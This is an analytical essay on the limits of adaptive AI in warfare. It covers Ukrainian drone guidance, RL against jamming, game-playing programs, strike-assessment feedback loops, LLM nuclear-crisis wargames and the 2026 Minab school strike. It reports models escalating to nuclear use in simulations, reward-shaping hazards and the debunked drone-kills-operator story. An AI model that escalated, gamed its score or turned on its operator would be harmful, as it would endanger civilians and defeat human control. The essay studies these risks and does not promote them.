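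Meanwhile, the military is under pressure to approve systems faster. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible if nothing has changed. But new weights leave a weapon looking the same, and the people who must decide whether they are a material change may not know what the weights do until they test them.

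Delay also does harm. If the old detector misses most launchers in snow, it will keep missing them while the new one is tested. But much of the work in a test is collecting and labelling images, which staff can do in advance. With a good set of images ready, comparing two versions class by class might take an afternoon, so it is hard to see a military reason for skipping the test.

### Ukraine's guided drones

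Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link. The pilot steers by live video, and jamming tends to get worse as the drone approaches the target. At that point, the pilot chooses a target on the screen, and terminal guidance software tracks it and steers the drone into it without further commands.

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* and Breaking Defense (2025) both report a three- or fourfold gain, but they take it from Bondar's work and so don't independently confirm it. Her ranges allow a wider spread, from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%).

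A strike can also count as a success without hitting a specific point. Bondar notes that the precision isn't very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike to land within a "reasonable radius." That may be enough against soldiers in the open but not against a tank.

The gain from autonomous guidance probably depends heavily on jamming. If the link survives the final approach a quarter of the time, and a pilot with a working link hits 60% of targets, the overall hit rate is 15%. Guidance that hits 75% of targets without a link would raise that rate fivefold. With no jamming, the pilot would hit 60%, and guidance would raise that only to 75%. An army that bought these drones for a war with less jamming could therefore expect a much smaller improvement, even if Bondar's figures are accurate.

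Automated guidance covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press. CSIS writes that target recognition used to work at 300 metres and now averages a kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. The extra distance lets the pilot hand over control before the jamming becomes severe, though at two kilometres the target takes up far fewer pixels.

AI-guided drones were still rare in early 2025. Breaking Defense reports Bondar's estimate of about 10,000, or 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, though she cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She thought the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, but Ukraine had published no target. Breaking Defense calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half the drones hit 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average hit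 rate is 45%, three times the original 15%, so better hit rates alone can't explain a twelve-fold increase.

Early guidance also struggled to hit moving targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, apparently from 2025, says Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. In the Ukrainian defence ministry's trials of September 2026, drones from six of seven companies hit a moving vehicle often enough to pass. This looks like progress, though a trial vehicle is easier to hit than a truck whose driver has seen the drone.

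Ukraine's developers made this progress partly by retraining publicly available AI models on combat footage. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in late 2024 that it had collected two million hours since 2022. One person watching 2,000 hours of footage a year would need a thousand years to see it all, so labelling limits the retraining cycle more than filming does. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced plans to let allied countries train their models on the country's combat data. The allies would get data that no test range can supply, though distribution shift could make the resulting models less useful outside Ukraine.

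A drone can act autonomously without learning in flight. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course after losing the signal. Russia's V2U reportedly selects targets without an operator. That makes it more autonomous but not necessarily more adaptive, because a fixed program can select targets.

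### Radar and jamming

Radars that adapt within an engagement have been in service for decades. A modern array steers its beam electronically and can switch between distant parts of the sky almost instantly, so its software has to choose where to look next. A simple rule is to look again at any object whose position has become too uncertain. The truck in the Kalman filter example has a variance of 20 after a reading, and this grows by 80 every second. If the limit is 400, the radar must look again within 4.75 seconds. A ship on a steady course might add only 5 per second and could wait 76 seconds. This fixed rule involves no learning, but it makes the radar check the truck 16 times as often as the ship.

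Radios and radars also change frequency to avoid jamming. The US Army's SINCGARS radios hop more than 100 times a second, following a secret sequence shared by the sender and receiver. If a jammer can cover three of ten channels, random hopping gets about 70% of transmissions through, whichever three the jammer covers.

A learning system might do better. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a score for each, and gradually favours those that scored well. If the jammer always covers the same three channels, the program finds a clear one, uses it 90% of the time, and tries channels at random the other 10% in case something has changed. It then gets 97% of its transmissions through.

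But the program now uses one channel most of the time. If the jammer moves to cover that channel and two others, only 7% of transmissions will get through until the program learns to switch. If the jammer is also learning, this can happen repeatedly. Random hopping does worse against a predictable jammer but guarantees 70% against one that adapts, which is a good reason to keep some randomness even in a system that learns.

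Researchers have tested most reinforcement learning for radar and spectrum management in simulation, and a few groups have taken it as far as laboratory hardware. In 2020, Charles Thornton and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the US Army Research Laboratory published a program that learned to change a radar's frequency and bandwidth to avoid interference from a communications system. They tested it in simulation and then on a prototype radar. Avoiding interference from a radio that isn't trying to stop the radar is much easier than resisting jamming, and a simulated jammer behaves only in ways its programmers thought of.

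Electronic warfare units have long adapted between missions. An aircraft's warning receiver compares incoming pulses with a library of known radars and applies the response listed for the closest match. When crews record an unfamiliar signal, analysts study it and send out an updated library. Updating the library, like retraining a detector, depends on having recorded the new signal, and an enemy can keep some radar settings unused until a war begins. In 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme to shorten the delay by having aircraft work out responses to unknown radars in flight. It is not publicly known whether any aircraft now in service does this.

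Project Spectrum Strike, which the counter-drone memorandum supports, uses AI for an easier task than countering a jammer. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer describes it as software that coordinates and authorises the US government's own use of radio frequencies. It may well prevent accidental interference between friendly radars, whose operators cooperate.

### How opponents respond

Camouflage, decoys and changed routines affect the error rates in different ways. Camouflage hides real targets and so lowers recall. Decoys add things that look like targets, which lowers precision. In the original table of 100 vehicles, the software flagged 17, of which eight were launchers. If the enemy adds 20 decoys and the software flags 16 of them, recall is still 80% but precision falls from 47% to 24%. Before the decoys, an army with 17 missiles could have attacked every flagged vehicle and hit all eight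 launchers. If it now picks 17 of the 33 flagged vehicles at random, it will hit about four launchers.

CSIS writes that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need constant new data as the enemy's evasion improves. The software may counter a particular decoy, especially if it was trained on many examples, but testers can measure its performance only against the decoys they have.

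Accuracy would decline even if the enemy learned nothing, because strikes remove mostly the easy targets. Suppose an army has 80 launchers parked carelessly and 20 hidden well, and the other side's detector finds 90% of the careless ones and 20% of the hidden ones. On the first day it finds 76 of the 100. If strikes destroy every launcher it finds, 24 remain, and 16 of them are hidden well. The same detector finds only 43% of these on the second day and 24% of the survivors on the third.

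Real crews learn by noticing which launchers survive and copying what their crews did. They may also capture the detection software. Ukrainian investigators, for example, found the recognition code on a Russian drone unencrypted. Someone with a working copy of a detector can test which disguises fool it without risking a launcher.

When a system screens people, the same process increases the proportion of innocent people on the list. In the earlier example of a million people, 1% of them members of an armed group, the system flagged 9,000 members and 9,900 others. Suppose the members find out that changing SIM cards raises their scores, and they stop doing it. The 9,900 others have no reason to think anyone suspects them, so they go on as before. If the system now flags only 3,000 members, precision falls from 48% to 23%. The leaked SKYNET slides, which listed some of the behaviours the NSA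 was looking for, have been public since 2015. Fear of surveillance can make matters worse if ordinary people start switching off their phones, which was one of the behaviours in the slides.

Operators may not notice any of this, because fewer flags could also mean that the enemy has left. The GAO lists gradual loss of performance among the concerns about AI that federal agencies buy, and an opponent who is trying to cause it will speed it up. To detect the loss, staff have to keep collecting independent evidence of what the system missed, which is expensive and gets harder as the enemy hides better. Retraining on the new disguises helps until the enemy changes them again.

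An opponent can change only so much. A launcher has to be large enough to carry its missile, and firing reveals its position. An air-defence radar can avoid a Harpy by staying switched off, but then it can't guide missiles at aircraft. A falling detection rate may therefore mean that the weapon is working, because the enemy is busy hiding. An army still shouldn't rely on last year's error rate when it decides what to attack.

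## How stakes and feedback differ from those in games

Adaptive software has had its clearest successes in games. Programs have beaten champions at board games and a fighter pilot in a simulator. The Pentagon paid for the simulator contest because it hoped the skill would carry over to real aircraft. This kind of learning depends on conditions that games provide but that are mostly absent in war.

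### How a program learns a game

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that researchers have tested against jamming, and practise by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. At first their moves are close to random. After each game, the software makes the winner's moves slightly more likely in similar positions and the loser's slightly less likely. A single game doesn't reliably show which moves were good or bad, because both players usually make some of each. Over enough games, though, good moves appear more often in wins.

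Detecting a small improvement can take thousands of trials. Suppose a certain move raises the chance of winning a game from 50% to 51%. After 100 games, the measured win rate will typically be off by five percentage points, which hides the improvement. After 10,000 games, the typical error is half a point, and the improvement starts to show. A computer can play 10,000 games in minutes, but an army that fought one battle a week would need about 190 years to fight as many battles.

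The method also needs fixed rules, an exact result at the end of each game, and an opponent bound by the same rules. The video game StarCraft II meets these conditions even though it resembles a war, with armies, supply and a mostly hidden map. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It learned first from recordings of human games and then by playing a league of other versions of itself, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Unlike in a real war, every unit in StarCraft has an exact strength and price, any enemy tank in view can be identified with certainty, and there are no civilians.

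### Hidden pieces

Commanders rarely know where all the enemy's forces are, but hidden information is a weaker reason than it used to be to doubt that success in games means much for war. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly chooses one of more than 10^33 possible arrangements of 40 pieces, whereas a Texas hold'em poker player has one of 1,326 possible hands. DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts, though the best humans remained stronger.

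A newer program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that training it cost only a few thousand dollars. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that could not adapt to him.

Ataraxos uses one neural network to propose moves and predict who will win, and another to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates many plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against each one, and shifts towards the moves that do best on average. The guessing network learned from self-play games with a full record of both sides' pieces, so the software could check every guess. Lavender's developers had no such record, only intelligence files that might be wrong.

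Training a program to play faster games well is also taking less computing power. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics processors. The only score it learned from was whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator can produce over 40 million frames a second on a single processor, and Sokota's team limits its claims to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

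### Five dogfights in a simulator

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 applied self-play to air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and a set of practice opponents for the eight competing teams. The opponents ranged in difficulty from one that flew straight at a fixed speed to one that had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. Each new version joined the pool of opponents once it won often enough.

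In the August 2020 final, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, fought an Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the service's elite weapons course. The program won all five fights, mostly with accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived those early passes only in the last fight, which aggressive manoeuvring prolonged. If the two were equally matched, the program would win all five fights only 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

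However, the program had what DeMay's team calls "perfect state information", an exact and continuous record of where both aircraft were and how they were moving. A real aircraft has to estimate the enemy's position from radar and other sensors, with errors like those of the radar tracking the truck. At a range of 600 metres, an error of one degree in the enemy's direction puts a shot about 10 metres off, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. The organisers tried to make the contest fair by showing the same information in Banger's headset, but he had to read it from displays, while the program received it as numbers.

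*AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (Breaking Defense, 2020) reports that a DARPA commentator credited the program with "superhuman aiming ability" and said that it worked in one limited scenario. The fights were one against one, with guns only, and nobody had to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA then moved this kind of software into a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and carries safety pilots who can take control. In December 2022 it flew with programs from four teams, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

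The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it flew against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some of the changes may have added features rather than corrected for differences between the simulator and real flight, so the total doesn't measure how inaccurate the simulator was, but it suggests that the developers couldn't use the software in a real aircraft without changing it.

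Defense News (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to take over. This is impressive for a new technology, but 21 flights are too few to show that pilots would rarely need to step in. Even if the chance of that were 13% on each flight, all 21 flights would finish without it about one time in 20. The software also changed between flights, so they did not all test the same program. The Pentagon did not publish who won the mock dogfights. The flights are good evidence that software trained largely in simulation can control a fighter in close manoeuvres, but they did not test whether it can decide whom to fight.

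### General models catch up

AlphaStar and Ataraxos each needed training for a particular game. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a general model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks, but only the 62.7% is comparable with other models' standard scores.

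After a rise like this in six months, an argument about military AI should rest on what software learns from rather than on which games it can't learn to play. ARC Prize notes that its puzzles have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Where war breaks the conditions

| | In a game | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and complete | Incomplete, and people can break them |
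| Score | Exact, at the end of every game | Disputed, and sometimes delayed for years |
| Replays | Millions, at almost no cost | None |
| Ground truth | Available after the game | Often never established |
| Opponent | Restricted to legal moves | Can attack the sensors, hide among civilians or change sides |
| Loss | The players start again | The dead stay dead |
| Rare disasters | Count as one loss | Can outweigh every success |

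Even in a simulator, a program learns slowly if its only feedback is whether it won or lost a long fight, so engineers often add smaller rewards, such as points for getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that these rewards can encourage behaviour the engineers never intended. War has no final score, and although an army can count targets destroyed, a program trained to raise that number would score higher by attacking easy targets of little importance, or by attacking more things that merely resemble targets.

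A famous story about this problem is false. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. According to PolitiFact's summary of his account, the drone killed its operator for refusing permission to attack and, after being trained not to do that, destroyed the communication tower the operator was using. News outlets around the world reported this as a test result, but nobody had run the simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the society's correction of 2 June, which says that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such a simulation, according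 to Task & Purpose.

The thought experiment illustrates a real risk of badly chosen scores, which DeMay's team describes in a milder form, but it isn't evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

An opponent can also exploit a system's weaknesses without breaking any rules. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a method for beating KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. They trained another program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into an unusual kind of position that it misjudged. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat KataGo too. KataGo still had this weakness after millions of games against itself because nothing led its copies to play that way. An enemy at war has much more to gain from finding such a weakness than a Go player does.

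### What an average can hide

The Generals.io program lost 67 of its 256 games, about a quarter, against one of the strongest human players, and it still deserved to be called superhuman. Win rate is a fair summary of performance in a game because every loss counts the same and each new game starts from scratch.

Suppose two programs each advise a warship on 10,000 approaching aircraft. Program A makes 100 mistakes, all of which let a surveillance drone pass. Program B makes 20, of which 19 let a drone pass and one leads the ship to shoot down an airliner with 200 people aboard. Program B is more accurate, at 99.8% compared with 99%, but almost anyone would prefer A. A ship's crew made a similar mistake in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people.

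Engineers could correct for this by making the score penalize the airliner error much more heavily. But they first have to find the error. If program B makes it once in 10,000 cases and testers run 1,000, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If they don't see it, they will correctly report that B made fewer mistakes than A in testing.

Permanent losses also make a high success rate less reassuring as the number of crises grows. A program that handles each crisis safely 99% of the time will get through about 990 of 1,000 simulated crises. If a single failure means a nuclear war, the chance of getting through 100 real crises without one is about 37%.

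### Finding out what a strike hit

Armies get much of their feedback from battle damage assessment. The US military divides it into physical damage, functional damage (whether the target can still do its job) and the effect on the larger system the target belongs to. If a missile hits a launcher under trees, drone video may show the physical damage within minutes. It could take days to find out whether the crew can still fire, and weeks to learn whether the enemy's missile force is any weaker.

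Analysts can answer all of these questions without checking whether the target was actually a launcher. A burning timber lorry looks much like a burning launcher through smoke, so analysts can report complete success after an attack on the wrong vehicle. The damage can even seem to confirm the misidentification. After the Kabul strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car, American officials cited a secondary explosion as a sign that the car had carried explosives. American investigators later concluded that a propane tank was the more likely cause.

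Strike damage is hard to assess accurately even when investigators can walk around the site. During the Kosovo war of 1999, American commanders said that NATO aircraft had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. A NATO review after the war put the number hit at 93. Newsweek reported in 2000 that an Air Force team on the ground had found only 14 wrecks. NATO argued that the Serbs had removed many of the others, and nobody has settled the true figure. The Serbs had also built decoys, and a hit on one could look like a destroyed tank from the air.

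People are harder to assess than tanks, especially after an explosion. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved their innocence after they were dead. The US government denied in 2016 that it treated all such men as combatants. Under such a practice, if a strike killed one known militant and three unidentified men, staff would record all four as militants. The report would contain no civilian deaths and no mistakes, even if the three men were neighbours and 75% of the dead were therefore civilians.

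Records like these could do further harm if used as training data. The neighbours' phones would serve as examples of militants' phones, and software trained on them would treat living near a militant as evidence of being one. There is no public evidence that an army has trained software on such records, but an engineer who received only the finished data could not detect the problem.

### Learning only from what was struck

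Suppose software gives scores to 1,000 objects and officers choose 100 of them to strike. Assessment teams later produce this record:

| Outcome | Objects | Logged as |
|---|---|---|
| Struck, confirmed as a target | 80 | Correct |
| Struck, confirmed as something else | 10 | Wrong |
| Struck, undetermined | 10 | Correct |
| Not struck | 900 | Never checked |

The recorded precision is 90%, but the true value could be anywhere from 80%, if all ten undetermined objects were mistakes, to 90%, if none were. The midpoint may be a poor guess. Some objects may be undetermined because they were hard to identify from the start, and mistakes are most likely on those.

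The 90% figure also measures the software and the officers together. If the software flagged 300 objects and the officers picked the 100 that looked most convincing, the software's precision across all 300 could be far lower. If an army later told its officers to trust the software more, it would no longer be using the process that produced the 90%.

Recall, the share of real targets that the strikes found, is unknown because nobody checked the other 900. It would be about 80% if those 900 included 20 real targets and about 30% if they included 200, but the record would be the same in both cases. A game program's recall can be measured because the computer can reveal every hidden piece after the game, including those that neither player attacked.

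An army could close part of the gap by checking a random sample without striking it. Suppose analysts examine 90 of the 900 closely and find nine targets. This suggests about 90 targets among all 900, and a recall of around 50%. Because the sample is small, the true recall could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds, but that is still much better than no estimate. The checks use drone time and analysts on objects that probably aren't targets, which is hard to justify to a commander who is short of both.

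Without such checks, retraining can make the gap permanent. If the software gives low scores to launchers parked in barns, and officers therefore never strike them, the next version will learn from a record in which launchers are never in barns. A game-playing program avoids this by sometimes trying moves that look bad to see how they turn out, but an army can't strike barns just to find out what is inside.

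### Looking where the last targets were

Surveillance can create a similar loop before anyone fires. Suppose two valleys have the same number of launchers, and drones find one launcher per ten hours of flight on average in either valley. In the first week, an army flies 50 hours over each and happens to find six launchers in the north and four in the south. Staff therefore divide the next 100 hours 60 to 40. They should expect to find six and four again. The second week's figures will look like independent confirmation that the north has more launchers, when they mostly reflect where the drones flew.

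The error grows if staff react more strongly. If they give the north 80 hours, they should expect to find eight launchers there and two in the south, and the north will appear four times as dangerous. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the same effect in police software in 2016. In their simulation, which used drug-crime records from Oakland, California, the software kept sending officers to the neighbourhoods where police had already recorded the most drug crime, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

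Dividing the number of finds by the hours flown corrects this false impression, because eight finds in 80 hours is the same rate as two in 20. This works only while some drones still fly over the south. If none do, they will find no launchers there, and a map of known targets will show the area as empty. Keeping a fixed share of flights for randomly chosen areas prevents this, but the drones will find fewer launchers this week if the north really does have more.

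Closer surveillance of one man can have the same effect, because software may interpret his longer record as a more suspicious life.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Simulation is still the only sensible way to study some events. Nobody can stage a real nuclear crisis to see how a model would advise a president, and there have been too few to learn from. A simulator can run a hundred in a morning and repeat one with a single detail changed, without hurting anyone. It can also cut a radio link or jam a radar at the worst moment, which a flight test can do only at some risk to the crew.

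*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which a language model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each leader could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three opening situations. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

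Those models are long out of date, and the setup had an important weakness. Another language model, GPT-3.5, summarized the results of each round of actions, so the players were responding partly to how that model represents the world. Rivera and colleagues caution that their results depend on the instructions they gave and don't strongly indicate how such systems would behave in general.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

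GPT-5.2's overall win rate is misleading. It won half of its games against the other models, but none of the four without a deadline and six of the eight with one. It also crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had used only open-ended crises would have called the model restrained, perhaps too passive. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

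Three all-out nuclear wars occurred in Payne's simulation, and a model deliberately chose only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that randomly replaced some actions with more extreme ones turned it into all-out war. This is a useful way to study how models deal with accidents. But Payne set the probability of an accident, so the number of simulated wars can't be used to estimate how likely a real one is.

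The 95% figure needs similar caution. The scenarios were, in Payne's words, "deliberately artificial", and every game ended with a winner. Some included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, which makes it harder to tell how much of Gemini's erratic play came from the model itself. Payne also compares the models with historical leaders, who knew that real people would die, rather than with human players in the same game. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

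Simulated crises are better at revealing a dangerous behaviour than at ruling one out. If a model suddenly escalates near a deadline in even one game, testers know that it can, and they have a reason to look for the same behaviour under other conditions. But a hundred games without escalation show only that the model did not escalate in the situations someone thought to include.

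## An outdated record: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American target database still listed it that way. The planners who selected the building were wrong about what it was because its record had not been updated after it became a school. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the missiles went astray.

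### From naval base to school

The best evidence for the change is satellite imagery, which people outside the government can check. In the Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found the school building stood inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The base was still less than 100 yards away in 2026. Just Security writes that the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink, and the school had had an online presence for years.

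Bloomberg's investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), found that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017 at the latest. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them in a system that was not linked to the main target database. People also reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said that the government had known about the conversion but that the information never reached the strike's planners.

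NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Imagery that old at the time of the strike would date from early 2019, yet a commercial image from 2018 already shows bright walls and a football pitch, both signs of a school. The officials' image may have been less sharp, or already seven years old at some earlier review. It is also possible that these signs were visible but nobody was looking for a school, in which case newer imagery alone would not have helped.

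### How many people died

The highest count of the dead, 175 or more, came early, from Turse (2026) in *Pentagon Report* on 11 March. Livingstone gives at least 168, attributed to UN and Iranian officials. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* repeats the 168 but also gives a later breakdown by the Minab prosecutor, who counted 156 dead, including 120 students aged 7 to 12 and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

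Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to connect siblings and parents. It recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The death count is probably the safest minimum, and it is within one of the prosecutor's total. The gap between 120 students and 123 children may only mean that some of the children who died weren't pupils. Bloomberg reports two missiles, while Tehran Times reports at least three.

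### What Washington has confirmed

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. By 11 March a preliminary review had found the United States responsible, according to the New York Times. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and then said he would accept the inquiry's results (Reuters, 2026). In June he told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base.

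The full investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. By early December, after the elections, no report had appeared. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days can't start while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

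The account of what went wrong inside the military therefore rests on officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Most of it comes from Bloomberg's sources, even though other outlets have repeated it. Those officials may have reasons to stress some failures over others, and outsiders cannot compare their version with the document.

Two outside judgements depend less on those officials. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that even the preliminary American findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake".

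### The database and the optional check

The main American record of potential targets is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, would automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, years before the Minab strike, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

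A database entry can keep its original label for ten years with no warning that it may be out of date, whereas a tracking filter's uncertainty grows when readings stop. Suppose, using invented rates, that an entry is 99% certain to be right on the day an analyst makes it, and that 2% of buildings like it become civilian each year. After ten years without a check, the chance that the entry is still right is about 81%, having fallen below a 95% threshold in the third year. Any rate above zero would eventually take it below that threshold, and the rate would be higher at a base that is selling buildings or walling them off.

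The New Indian Express, retelling Bloomberg's account, says that confidence in the military label at Minab stayed high as the target went before intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If they all relied on the same entry, their agreement was no further evidence that the label was correct. Just Security writes that officers at Central Command, which conducted the attack, reportedly drew up coordinates from the DIA's coding without checking whether it was current.

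Target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine, could have caught the outdated record. It checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target and is separate from the commander's decision about whether to strike. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. If nobody did, the attack on more than 1,000 targets went ahead without this check. Vetting that took place but still approved a school with a playground painted on the ground would raise even greater doubts about the other targets it approved.

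### What is known of Maven's part

Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old label, alongside other potential targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists and checking them against the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

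The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear where they got that idea. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for supplying accurate data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. It may be that staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, and that the company had never promised it would.

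Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes a narrower role for such models, in which they scan and summarise documents. Neither article says that Claude processed the Minab entry, and The New Indian Express stresses that the available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school on its own.

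### Old records, fast software or too little checking

Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists over decades. The dates support them, since the wall was up by 2016 and the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, so the label was out of date before the software existed. Human reviewers then had years of peacetime to correct it and did not. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, which makes the neglect easier to understand.

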